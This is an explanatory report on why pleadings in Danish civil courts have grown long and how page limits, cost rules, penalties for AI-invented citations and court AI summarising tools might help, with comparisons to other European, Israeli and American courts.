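The American and German case numbers are the least applicable to Denmark. Waage and Herzog complained about the size of the pleadings, not about a rise in new cases, and the Danish district courts closed more civil cases than they received in the first half of 2025. A Danish plaintiff normally pays a court fee and may have to pay the other side's costs after losing, so the conditions that leave the German social courts open to more cases do not exist in a car case. But the American rise occurred in courts that charge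 a $405 fee, so Denmark could still see more self-represented litigants, though that would be a separate problem from lawyers who write too much.

The 23% rise in docket entries in American lawyers' cases is more relevant. It is consistent with Herzog's claim that lawyers are giving courts more to deal with, and it comes from records rather than memory. But it does not prove that AI was the cause, and American lawyers file many separate motions that have no equivalent in a Danish civil case.

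In the United States, where ChatGPT was developed, the number of entries per case did not rise clearly until 2025, more than two years after its release. Danish lawyers seem to have started using AI later than most, so it is unlikely to explain much of any growth in their pleadings before 2025.

Danish courts could easily copy the American method by counting how many documents each side uploads in a case. That would detect extra rounds of pleadings but miss the car case, because a 120-page statement of claim counts as one document.

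## Would page limits or penalties shorten the pleadings?

A page guideline would probably shorten the longest statements of claim, and the Danish lower courts could adopt one without a new law. It would do less to shorten hearings, because a lawyer can raise twenty grounds in two pages and still need a day and a half to argue them. Fines and bans have had little effect on length so far, since nearly all punish false statements about the law.

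Herzog said that judges had discussed taking inspiration from the Supreme Court. He did not describe a proposal, and it could be anything from a new sentence in the district courts' guide to a rule that lets judges refuse to read past page 20.

### What can a judge do today?

A judge can best prevent a 120-page statement of claims at the preparatory meeting, before the lawyer has written it. In the car case, the judge could tell both lawyers that four pages will do and discourage them from filing a summary pleading, a fuller document that Danmarks Domstole consider useful mainly in complicated cases. The lawyers could ignore this advice, because section 357 of the Administration of Justice Act lists what a statement of claims must contain but sets no maximum length. Most lawyers would probably follow it anyway to avoid annoying the judge who will decide their case.

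The judge can also narrow the issues the parties need to write about. Before the meeting, the buyer's lawyer should contact the dealer's lawyer to find out which facts and legal points they disagree on. If the dealer accepts that the gearbox failed after two months, the buyer no longer needs three pages and a witness to prove it. The judge can call another meeting later to check whether the planned witnesses are still relevant. A party can also ask the court to deal with part of the claim first, but the district courts are reluctant to agree.

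Judges have firmer control over hearing time. The lawyers estimate at the preparatory meeting how many hours the hearing will take, and the claimant must file a final schedule no later than the statement of claims. The schedule shows when the opening presentation begins and ends, when each witness appears and how much time is left for closing arguments. A judge who holds the lawyers to a one-day schedule prevents Herzog's extra half day, even if the pleadings are long.

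The Supreme Court (Højesteret) already works this way. Lawyers who want more than one day must send the court a detailed schedule and explain why they need the extra time, at least a week before the preparatory telephone meeting. A court day lasts from 9 a.m. to 2 p.m., or four hours and 20 minutes without the breaks. Under the court's 2023 guidance, even cases with extraordinarily extensive facts normally got no more than five days.

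A district court cannot simply copy this timetable. The Supreme Court takes any new testimony during the preparation, so its hearing consists almost entirely of lawyers' speeches. In the car case, the judge has to hear testimony from the buyer, the dealer and perhaps a mechanic at the hearing. The judge could still set strict time limits for the speeches, which are most likely to grow when the lawyers add grounds.

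Strict speaking times may make the pleadings longer, though. A lawyer who gets 40 minutes instead of two hours will want to put the rest in writing. The Supreme Court avoids this problem by setting both a schedule for the speeches and a page guideline for the pleadings. A district court that limited only the speeches would save hearing time but might give the judge more to read.

### Who pays for the extra pages?

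Danish courts have long been able to make a party pay for wasted work. Section 310 of the original Administration of Justice Act, *Lov af 26. Marts om Rettens Pleje* (1909), covered a party whose fault caused wasted meetings, useless evidence or other superfluous steps. The textbook *Civilprocessen* classes today's equivalent, section 318, as a rule based on fault, so it depends on how a party behaved and not only on who won. If the buyer wins but has filed three pointless pleadings, the judge could make him pay the dealer's costs of answering them.

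The rule is harder to apply to the 120-page statement of claims. The buyer had to file a statement anyway, so the 116 unnecessary pages are not obviously a separate step. The judge would also have to find the lawyer at fault for including them, although no rule limited the statement to four pages. A published page guideline would make that finding easier, even if there were no penalty for exceeding it.

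The ordinary rules on costs do little to discourage length. *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 9 fra Folketingets Retsudvalg*, a written answer from the Danish Ministry of Justice to a parliamentary committee, explains that the loser normally pays the winner's costs, but that the court awards a standardised amount for lawyers' fees, which can be lower than the real bill. One advantage is that a buyer who wins doesn't automatically get more money for having filed 120 pages. However, if the dealer wins, he may not recover the 6,000 kroner his lawyer charged for reading them.

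A judge can adjust the amount. In the statement of claims, lawyers may argue for a higher or lower figure within the courts' indicative range, or for one outside it. The dealer's lawyer will rarely be able to use that document to complain about the buyer's statement, because both are normally due on the same day. The lawyer will usually have to raise the complaint at the hearing, where the judge can still take it into account.

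Costs awarded under these rules go to the other party, so nobody pays the court for the judge's three hours of reading. Court fees don't depend on the length of the pleadings. A claimant pays 750 or 1,500 kroner to file the case and later a scheduling fee of up to 160,000 kroner, which the court calculates from the value of the dispute.

The court refunds the scheduling fee if the parties settle at least two weeks before the hearing, but the statements of claims are normally due on that same date. A dealer who decides to settle after reading the buyer's statement has usually missed the refund deadline. If the statements were due four weeks before the hearing, the parties would have time to reconsider, and the judge would have time to ask for a shorter version.

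Stricter rules on costs could deter people with good cases from going to court. In *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 467*, an answer to parliament from the 2024–25 session, the justice minister wrote that he had no plans to change the current rules. He cited an expert report's warning that full reimbursement helps a party who is sure of winning but increases the financial risk for everyone else. If the loser had to pay for every hour the winner's lawyer spent, a buyer who sued a large dealer would risk paying for the dealer's 120 pages of pleadings as well as his own.

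### A guideline or a limit?

The lower courts could introduce a page guideline quickly. District and high court judges wrote the first version of the district courts' guide after talking to colleagues and the Bar Council's committee on procedure. They then consulted the lawyers' organisations and all the courts, and have revised the guide several times since. The high courts could change their own guide in a similar way.

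A binding page limit would probably require a change in the law. Under section 357(4) of the Act, the presidents of the two high courts, Vestre and Østre Landsret, may make rules on the form of the bundle after negotiating with the Bar Council, and they have done so. The bundle is the collection of documents for the hearing, so this power does not cover the lawyers' arguments. This may explain why the Supreme Court could dismiss an appeal over an incorrectly prepared bundle but has set no penalty for an overlong summary pleading. Parliament could pass a short amendment extending the power to statements of claims.

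A page limit would reduce judges' reading much more if a few pleadings had become very long than if all of them had grown by a few pages. In the earlier example of 100 statements of claims, 95 have five pages and five have 120, for a total of 1,075 pages. A 20-page limit would cut the total almost in half, to 575, and only five of the 100 lawyers would have to shorten their statements. But if every statement had grown from five pages to ten, the judges would have 1,000 pages to read, and a 20-page limit would not reduce that total.

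The right number of pages is hard to choose. Twenty would be five times what Waage thinks a small car case needs, but might be too few for a dispute over a leaking hospital roof with six subcontractors. A lawyer who used to write five pages might also take a 20-page guideline as a sign that the court expects more. Judges could base the number on the value of the case, as they do with the scheduling fee, but value is a poor measure of complexity. A claim over a 3-million-kroner loan that the borrower simply hasn't repaid needs less explanation than one over a 150,000-kroner bathroom with three defects and two plumbers.

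The Supreme Court's figure has risen by five pages since 2023, so a guideline does not stop documents from growing. The court's guideline also works under unusually good conditions, because relatively few lawyers are allowed to appear there and many of them return. Its judges also give informal feedback by telephone to lawyers who ask in advance, which mainly helps those appearing there for the first time. A district court judge could do the same after a car case, and five minutes of advice about which pages helped might influence the lawyer's next pleading more than a recommended page count.

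### Binding limits in other countries

Slovenia has gone further than the Danish Supreme Court. Under Article 494a of its Civil Procedure Act, a court hearing a commercial dispute can order the parties to limit the length of their filings. Damjan Orož, the president of Slovenia's Supreme Court, thinks existing measures solve only part of the problem. He wrote in a legal journal that the number and length of filings had grown beyond reasonable bounds, and he called for a wider debate on how long they should be allowed to be, Slovenske novice reports. The article gives no figures for the growth or for the effect of Article 494a.

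The EU's General Court, which hears most cases that companies and individuals bring against EU institutions, uses fixed page limits instead. US federal appeal courts limit the number of words, and lawyers must certify that they have complied.

| Court | Document | Normal maximum | Room for complex cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Supreme Court | Summary pleading | 15–20 pages, as a guideline | Yes, and no set penalty for a longer document |
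| Slovenian courts in commercial disputes | Filings generally | Whatever the court orders | The court can set the limit to suit the case |
| EU General Court, most direct actions | Application or defence | 50 pages | The court can allow more if the issues are particularly complex |
| American federal appeal courts | Main brief | 13,000 words, or 30 pages | A party can ask permission to exceed the limit |

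At 350 words a page, a 13,000-word main brief in an ordinary American federal appeal would run to about 37 pages. The 120 pages about a car would be more than three times as long.

In 2016 the American courts lowered their limit from 14,000 words, partly in response to complaints that briefs were too long. The committee that drafted the change expected judges to allow longer briefs in complex cases, which partly answers the objection that difficult cases need room. But judges have to spend time on each request for more pages, so a limit would save little time if half the lawyers asked to exceed it.

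None of this proves that limits save time. Limits may make arguments to the EU court and the American appeal courts more concise, but judges might have skimmed the extra pages without losing much time. Denmark could test this by introducing a length guideline in 12 of its 24 district courts for a year and comparing hearing hours as well as word counts, since hearings may stay the same length even if pleadings get shorter.

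Slovenia's approach would suit Danish judges better than a single page limit for every case. At the preparatory meeting, the judge knows what the dispute is about and could allow four pages for a case about a gearbox and 40 for one about a hospital. But the judge would have to know the case well enough by then to choose a sensible limit.

### What could a limit do wrong?

A lawyer who cuts a ground to save space may lose it for good, because the court can consider only grounds the parties have raised. If that ground turns out to have been the strongest, the client can reasonably blame the limit.

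The danger is smaller if the limit applies to explanation and not to the number of grounds, since a lawyer can raise a ground in one sentence. Lawyers would first cut case summaries and general passages about human rights, which are what Waage complained about. But such a limit would also leave many weak grounds in place, and the judge would still have to hear argument on them. To shorten the hearing, the judge would have to persuade the lawyer to withdraw some grounds, or at least to rank them by importance.

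People without lawyers would find a page limit harder to meet. Someone in a dispute with a dealer, for example, may not know whether the date they complained matters more than the dealer's rudeness on the phone. A chatbot can cut 30 pages to four in seconds, but it may remove the date and keep the description of the rudeness. The court should therefore return an overlong document with an explanation and a new deadline instead of rejecting it. The problem is smaller in the simplified procedure, because the court normally writes the final summary itself.

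Lawyers can also move text to another document. The Danish courts' web portal creates the writ and the defence from what the parties type into its fields, but lawyers write later pleadings elsewhere and upload them as files. In an appeal to a high court, they can upload their arguments as a supplement to the appeal writ. If a new rule covered only the statement of claims, a lawyer could file a four-page statement and refer the judge to a 116-page annex.

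Moving some of the text out of the pleadings would be an improvement. If the judgments are in the collection of legal sources, with the relevant lines marked, the judge can look up the two that matter and ignore the rest. But if arguments are moved to an annex, the judge may have to search for them. The EU's General Court has dealt with this by refusing to look in annexes for arguments that should be in the pleading itself. A Danish page limit would need a similar rule, or lawyers would move the extra pages into annexes.

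### Would a fee discourage long filings?

German proposals for the social courts include rules on the length of filings and a fee of 15 euros. The VdK, a large association representing pensioners, people with disabilities and others who depend on social security, objects to the proposals. The fee is small for most people but not for someone on basic benefits, which pay a single adult a standard rate of 563 euros a month in 2026. The people most likely to give up because of the fee would include some whom the authority had wrongly refused money.

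The fee would also be the same for two pages as for 800. It might reduce the number of cases, which is the German courts' main complaint, but it would give nobody a reason to write less. Claimants in Denmark already pay at least 750 kroner to start a case, so they would hardly notice another 15 euros.

A fee for each page above a limit would target length more directly. At 50 kroner a page, a buyer who filed 100 pages over the limit would pay 5,000 kroner, a little less than the other side's lawyer charges to read the document. But a wealthy party could still pay to overwhelm a poorer one with extra pages, and courts would have to decide whether photographs, tables and quotations counted. The Danish judges don't suggest such a fee in their published remarks.

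### Courts punish false law, not long documents

Most lawyers punished by courts or disciplinary bodies over AI had misled the court about the law. A Danish lawyer was fined 10,000 kroner for citing judgments that did not exist. Realtid reports that the district court in Eskilstuna, Sweden, called a lawyer's filings "AI slop" and cut his fee after he cited four invented Supreme Court decisions. The Estonian appeal court that reduced a defence lawyer's pay by as much as two thirds also objected to false references.

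A disciplinary judge in the Dutch city of Den Bosch came somewhat closer to punishing poor quality in general when he reprimanded a lawyer for shoddy legal work caused by careless use of AI. Computable's *Nieuw Europees netwerk onderzoekt ai in de rechtbank* (2026) reports the reprimand but does not mention length.

The heaviest penalty came from the European Court of Human Rights, which in November 2026 barred a Romanian lawyer from representing or assisting anyone before it for two years. According to Rett24's *Advokat bannlyses fra EMD i to år* (2026), some of the judgments cited in her filing did not exist, some quotations did not appear in the real judgments she attributed them to, and other real judgments were irrelevant or contradicted her argument. She admitted using AI and said she had not checked the case law sufficiently, but the court concluded that she had not checked it at all.

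Irrelevant judgments were thus part of the case against her, and they resemble the material in Waage's 120 pages. The court also banned her because its staff had spent considerable time verifying her references and writing to others involved, which it considered incompatible with its real work. A lawyer whose citations were all genuine but mostly useless would still have been in a much stronger position. Arnfinn Bårdsen, the court's vice-president, told Rett24 that, as he understood it, this was the first time the court had uncovered such misuse of AI.

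The court used Rule 44D, which its *Rules of Court* now list under exclusion from representation or assistance. An earlier version expressly allowed the court to refuse all or part of any "prolix" (needlessly wordy) submission. The court also lets people attach no more than 20 pages of extra text to its application form. It evidently considers some restrictions on length compatible with a fair hearing, although its applicants have normally already been through their national courts.

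American judges have focused on falsehood as well. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the law professor Harry Surden, speaking at a conference at Stanford, said there were at least 1,000 recorded incidents of lawyers filing invented citations in federal courts. One federal appeal court reprimanded a lawyer whose AI tool had cited real cases but made up quotations from them. It also set aside the result and gave the defendant a new lawyer, so the court had to repeat part of its work. A Californian appeal court reprimanded a trial judge who had signed an order without checking the parties' citations.

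Invented judgments are easier to punish than excessive length because a court can check whether a judgment exists, and no client benefits from a fake one. To punish length, a judge would have to show that the lawyer should have known that some pages were useless. The lawyer could reply that those pages might have decided the case, and that leaving them out would have failed the client. A fixed limit avoids this argument because the judge only has to count the pages.

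### Could penalties for false citations make pleadings shorter?

They could, if lawyers responded by checking everything they file. If the 120 pages cite 40 judgments and each takes ten minutes to check, then checking them and spending three hours reading the document would take almost ten hours. That would cost nearly 20,000 kroner at the rate of 2,000 kroner an hour used earlier. A lawyer who expected to do this work for every pleading would probably cite five judgments instead of 40.

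The 10,000-kroner fine is a weak incentive by itself. In this example, a lawyer who reads the document but doesn't check the judgments saves about 13,300 kroner, which is more than the fine, and most false citations may go undetected. Publicity probably matters more. A lawyer who appears in the newspapers for inventing law, or for filing a document he hasn't read, as Kaya admitted doing, can lose clients worth far more than 10,000 kroner. The two-year ban also deprives the Romanian lawyer of all her work at that court, though few lawyers depend on that court for their income.

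Cutting fees works only where a court decides the lawyer's pay, as it does for state-appointed defence counsel. In the car case, the buyer pays his own lawyer. Cutting fees for long pleadings would also achieve less than it once did. A court could refuse to pay for 50 of the 60 hours a lawyer had spent writing 120 pages, but a lawyer who produces them with a chatbot in four hours can lose at most four hours' pay.

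Danish lawyers already have professional duties that cover much of this. Danmarks Domstole require a lawyer to draw up any pleading that comes from a law firm, although it needs no signature. A lawyer can reasonably claim to have drawn up a pleading after carefully editing a chatbot's draft, but not after uploading the draft unread. In its guide to good litigation, the Bar Council (Advokatrådet, 2019) advises lawyers to prepare their documents well and early so that they can focus on what is relevant in court. It also asks them to show appropriate consideration for the other side and the court as well as looking after their client.

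The guide dates from before ChatGPT, but its advice applies equally to chatbot text. It does not specify how much consideration is appropriate when a client wants every possible argument included. With a page guideline, the lawyer could tell the client that the judge has asked for four pages.

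## Can courts use AI to handle long pleadings?

AI can already help a judge find the important parts of a long pleading, but it cannot guarantee that the remaining pages contain nothing important. The judge still has to read those pages or check them another way. Israel's courts have built a tool to help judges with long pleadings, and Czech and German judges are waiting for theirs. The Danish courts' published plans for AI mostly concern administrative work.

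### From 120 pages to a list

When the car buyer's lawyer uploads the 120-page statement of claims, a program built on a language model could process it together with the dealer's defence and the evidence. It would first extract the claims, such as repayment of 250,000 kroner with interest, and then the grounds, grouping those that are repeated in different words. For example, "The gearbox was defective at delivery" on page 9 and "the car did not conform to the contract" on page 64 may be the same ground. The program would list each ground with the emails and witnesses the buyer relies on and the dealer's answer. It would also look up every judgment the lawyer cites.

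| Task | How the judge can check the result | Does the judge have to read everything? |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the claims | Compare them with the lawyer's own list of claims | No |
| Check that cited judgments exist | Look up the few that the program could not find | No |
| Match grounds to evidence and answers | Open the page behind each match | Only to find matches the program missed |
| List and group the grounds | Open the page behind each ground | Yes, to be sure that none is missing |

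If the program gives a page number for each entry, the judge can easily catch a wrong one by checking that page. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no page number to check. If the program overlooks a ground on page 87 that could decide the case, the judge still has to deal with it in the judgment but has no reason to look there.

Even a reliable program will miss some grounds. If it finds each ground 98% of the time and a statement contains twelve, it will find all twelve in about 78% of such statements (0.98^12) and miss at least one in more than a fifth of them. At 99.5%, it would miss at least one in about one statement in 17. These rates are invented, and a real program would probably miss badly worded grounds most often.

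A full reading takes nearly three hours. Reading a four-page summary takes six minutes, and checking the pages behind twelve grounds at three minutes each takes another 36. A judge who stops there saves about two hours, but one who then reads the whole document adds 42 minutes. The researcher Joshua Yuvaraj argues that checking the output often uses up the time that generative AI saves in legal work, which he calls the verification paradox. Realtid's *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan* discusses his argument in relation to American lawyers' bills, but it applies equally to judges.

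The parties could do some of the checking. In small claims they already have 14 days to correct the court's summary. A judge in an ordinary case could send the program's list to both lawyers and ask whether anything is missing. The buyer's lawyer knows which grounds he raised, so he would need only a few minutes to check the list. But the statement of claims normally arrives two weeks before the hearing, so a 14-day deadline would run out on the day of the hearing. The lawyers would have to answer faster or file earlier.

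Checking citations is simpler, but it also has limits. Denmark's public database contains only selected judgments, according to IRCAI's *Anonymisation of judgments in Domsdatabasen (Court database)*, an entry in a list of AI projects kept by a research centre under UNESCO, so a judgment that the program can't find there may still be real. The court can ask the lawyer for a copy, which should be in the collection of legal sources anyway.

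A check that the cited judgments exist would also have passed the statement of claims that Erbil Kaya sent to the Supreme Court, because all seven judgments in it were real. To catch his errors, a program would have to compare each summary with the judgment. If it reported that the lawyer had described a parent but the judgment described a person without children, the judge could confirm the mistake in a minute.

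### Nine paragraphs that nobody wrote

A Norwegian tax case shows how badly a summary of the parties' arguments can go wrong. In August 2026 Hardanger and Voss District Court dismissed part of a property tax suit by the smelting company Ineos against the municipality of Ullensvang. The court's order contained nine paragraphs of arguments that Ineos never made. Both the summary and the court's reasoning omitted the one argument Ineos did make, that a party cannot be required to use a complaint procedure the law does not offer.

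The municipality had won, but it agreed that the court had misstated its arguments too. It said the order gave them one to one and a half pages, with much fuller reasoning than it had thought necessary. The summary had therefore made the case longer, whether a person or AI wrote it.

Ineos suspected that the district court had used AI in its order. Rett24's *Kjennelse opphevet etter KI-mistanke* (2026) reports that the site ran the order through the detector Pangram, which rated the account of the parties' arguments as entirely AI-generated and the court's own assessment as entirely human. Gulating Court of Appeal did not decide whether the district court had used AI. It set the order aside because the district court's reasons were inadequate, whatever the cause, and rejected the municipality's view that the errors had made no difference.

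Both parties spotted the errors, which gives some support to letting lawyers check the list. But they saw the summary only after the court had decided. The dispute began with the tax for 2020 and had already been to Norway's Supreme Court once, so the parties did not need another round of proceedings.

### What do the Danish courts plan?

Danish lawyers proposed AI for judges more than three years before the two judges complained about lawyers' pleadings. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the trade association Danske Advokater presented a list of ideas to parliament's legal affairs committee. One line of its slide presentation, *Møde med Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2023), suggested AI as decision support, which it said could give judges a quicker overview and help them write judgments faster. The association did not say how such a tool would work.

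The courts' own plans are more modest. In its digital strategy for 2024 to 2027, Danmarks Domstole promised to examine where AI could help and to write rules for using it responsibly, as part of an AI strategy due in 2025. The automation projects it described were small. The Court Administration had tested a software robot that calculates travel allowances for about 15,000 lay judges, and was working on another that sets up sound files for recording testimony. It had also analysed automatic scheduling, but for criminal cases.

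For civil cases, the strategy promised a faster, more stable computer system and an easier way for outside users to create cases on the web portal. These changes would help the people who file documents more than the judges who read them. The strategy also acknowledged that the courts depend on outdated systems, which makes it harder to add a new tool to the portal.

Danmarks Domstole's action plan for 2025 repeated the promise to settle an AI strategy that year. It also announced pilot projects with generative AI and speech-to-text, mainly to ease administrative work. It is unclear whether the courts finished the strategy on time. In May, the Danish Court Administration (2026) was still gathering information on how European courts use AI for translation and speech-to-text, and it asked Estonia's justice ministry about a system that transcribes court hearings there.

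Danish courts use AI on one kind of legal text, the judgments they publish in the database. Before publication, a program suggests which names and other details to remove, and an employee reviews the result. This is easier than summarising a pleading, but catching a name the program missed also requires reading the whole judgment.

None of these plans describes a tool for reading or checking pleadings. The pilots could still lead to one, since a general chatbot approved for administrative work can also summarise a statement of claims. The courts would then need rules on whether judges may use it that way.

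### What other countries have built

Israel has gone furthest. Its court administration built a chat tool on Google's Gemini model and tested it with 1,000 judges and legal assistants. The tool was then due to reach all 1,650 judges and assistants within a month, according to the Israeli business newspaper Globes. It summarises pleadings and testimony, compares expert opinions and arranges the results in tables. It uses only the documents in the case, with no access to the open internet or case-law databases, so it cannot check whether a cited judgment exists.

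Ami Kobo, a senior judge at the district court in Lod, told Globes that he was suspicious at first but now feels the tool saves him time. For example, he can ask it to collect every witness's version of one event. He also said it makes mistakes and he has to check it. The developers have since added a function that shows the source of an answer.

The administration expects legal assistants to check the tool's output before the judge does, so some of the time saved for judges becomes work for assistants. The published figures show how many people use the tool, not how much time it saves. One judge feels that he works faster, which is a good reason to measure the effect but doesn't establish it.

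The Czech figure is larger and less certain. Roman Horáček, vice-president of the High Court in Prague, says a system called iSoud could free more than 229,000 hours of judges' work a year, Lupa.cz reports. That would be about 76 hours for each of the country's roughly 3,000 judges, or less than two hours a week, which is plausible for a good tool. But Horáček was promoting the project at a conference, and judges may not start using iSoud for some months, so nobody can have measured the saving.

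A Czech judge would upload the writ and the defence to iSoud, or in an appeal the judgment and the appeal document. iSoud would return a summary. The judge would then choose how to decide, and iSoud would prepare material for that decision.

Sven Rebehn, who runs the German Association of Judges, complained that courts still lacked tools for bringing order to filings of hundreds of pages, although law firms had worked with AI for some time. There are promising pilots for air passengers' claims and tenancy disputes, but he said that courts generally would not get these tools before 2027, Presse Augsburg reports. The official plan is more optimistic. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, the national AI strategy from the summer of 2025 should be largely implemented by the end of 2026. Rebehn was putting pressure on the states that have been slow to digitalise their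 courts, so he had reason to stress what is missing. But even if the strategy is largely implemented on time, judges in small courts may still have no tools to use.

Swedish judges are impatient too, and some are waiting for clearer guidelines. Ola Holmén, acting head of the academy that trains them, told *Rektorn* that the courts should not be the first to use AI (Karpmyr, 2026). Courts that wait can learn from others' mistakes, but only if the others record what happens.

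So far, courts mostly don't use AI to handle long pleadings. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) had 176 digital tools for courts on its list by June 2026. Of the 51 it added for 2025, 33 support decisions, a category that includes summarising texts. Yet CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) found that countries had no systematic way of collecting data on what the tools achieve, and that developers often pursue the technology for its own sake instead of starting from a defined problem.

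Several judges in San Diego County tried AI but gave up because it produced inaccurate information, Saxena reports. Yvonne Campos, a judge there, described the finding, which comes from a survey sent to 135 judges in the county. Only about 15 of them (10 to 12%) answered, so the survey is weak evidence about American judges in general.

### Who gets to see the documents?

A dispute about a gearbox involves little confidential information, but other civil cases involve medical records or business plans. The parties have to give these to the court, but they have not agreed to let a technology company process them.

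The projects protect data in different ways. Israel's tool works in a closed environment. iSoud's developers say they replace names and other identifying details before the text reaches the company that runs the language model, and restore them afterwards. Estonia's transcription system runs on state-controlled computers, and the Danish Court Administration asked who has access to the data on them.

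Replacing names does not fully protect people's identities. "The only orthopaedic surgeon in the town" identifies a person without naming them, and a program that removes such details may remove facts the judge needs. Running the model on the court's own computers avoids sending the file to an outside company but costs the court more.

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be assessed for their effect on fundamental rights, and CEPEJ expects that court tools may count as high-risk. A Danish project that starts now should plan for such an assessment.

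### Will judges trust the summary too much?

In October 2026, the Norwegian bar association raised the issue of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, in its response to draft guidance on AI from the country's court administration. The guidance would let judges use AI to write first versions of factual summaries, correct language and check consistency. *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI* (Gräsberg, 2026) reports the bar's objection that a well-written draft that seems balanced can steer the later analysis, even if the judge only meant to use it as an aid.

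This is a serious objection to summaries in prose. If the program's summary of the car case starts with the buyer's late complaint, the judge may read everything else with that in mind, although the lawyers gave the complaint only one line. The bar would allow AI to polish language or structure only after the judge has finished the text. That removes most of the risk but also most of the time saved, because the judge has already done the reading.

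Irish judges have a more permissive rule. They may use AI to summarise information but should not use it for legal research or analysis, according to Irish Legal News' *Irish judges told they can use AI for some tasks*. In a long pleading, summary is hard to separate from analysis, because deciding that page 9 and page 64 state the same ground is legal analysis, and so is leaving out a ground because it looks unimportant.

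A list of grounds in the order they appear, with page numbers and the lawyer's own words, would influence the judge less than an essay would. iSoud makes the judge choose the outcome before it prepares arguments for it, which helps keep the system from steering that choice. But a judge who then receives well-phrased support for a first impression may have less reason to reconsider it.

### Does a human still have to read it?

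Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, has stressed that the right to an impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge, according to HackerNoon's *Courts Are Drowning in Cases*. Her point applies mainly to AI that decides cases, because a judge still decides when a tool only summarises the pleadings. The harder problem arises when the judge reads only the summary. A party has a right to have the court properly examine its arguments, and if the program leaves out a ground, nobody at the court examines it.

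One argument for AI tools is that judges already skim long pleadings. A judge who has spent two hours on irrelevant case summaries may also miss a decisive sentence on page 87, and a program does not get tired. A fair test would give judges the same long pleadings with and without the tool, then count the hours they spend and the decisive points they miss. If judges missed fewer points with the tool, it would be odd to defend unaided reading as a protection of the parties' rights.

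The parties would still need to know that the court had used a program and what the program had produced. The Norwegian bar wants clear requirements for transparency and for records that let others trace how a court used AI. Sending the lawyers the list of grounds before the hearing would partly meet both requirements.

### Longer pleadings for a faster reader

If judges can get through 120 pages in 42 minutes, lawyers have less reason to keep a pleading short. A lawyer might repeat an important ground on ten pages to make sure that the program picks it up. Saxena reports that Shlomo Klapper, founder of the legal AI company Learned Hand, expects cheaper legal services to increase the number of court cases. Lawyers would have a similar kind of incentive to write longer pleadings, because a long pleading would lose them even less goodwill than it does now. But there is no evidence yet that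 courts' summarising tools make pleadings longer.

The dealer would still have to pay for the extra pages, because his lawyer cannot rely on the court's summary to find everything that needs an answer. The lawyer would have to read the whole statement, or buy a similar tool and check its results.

A summarising tool also does little to shorten the hearing. Twelve additional grounds would add 36 minutes to the judge's checking, but four hours to oral argument if each of the two lawyers spent ten minutes on every ground.
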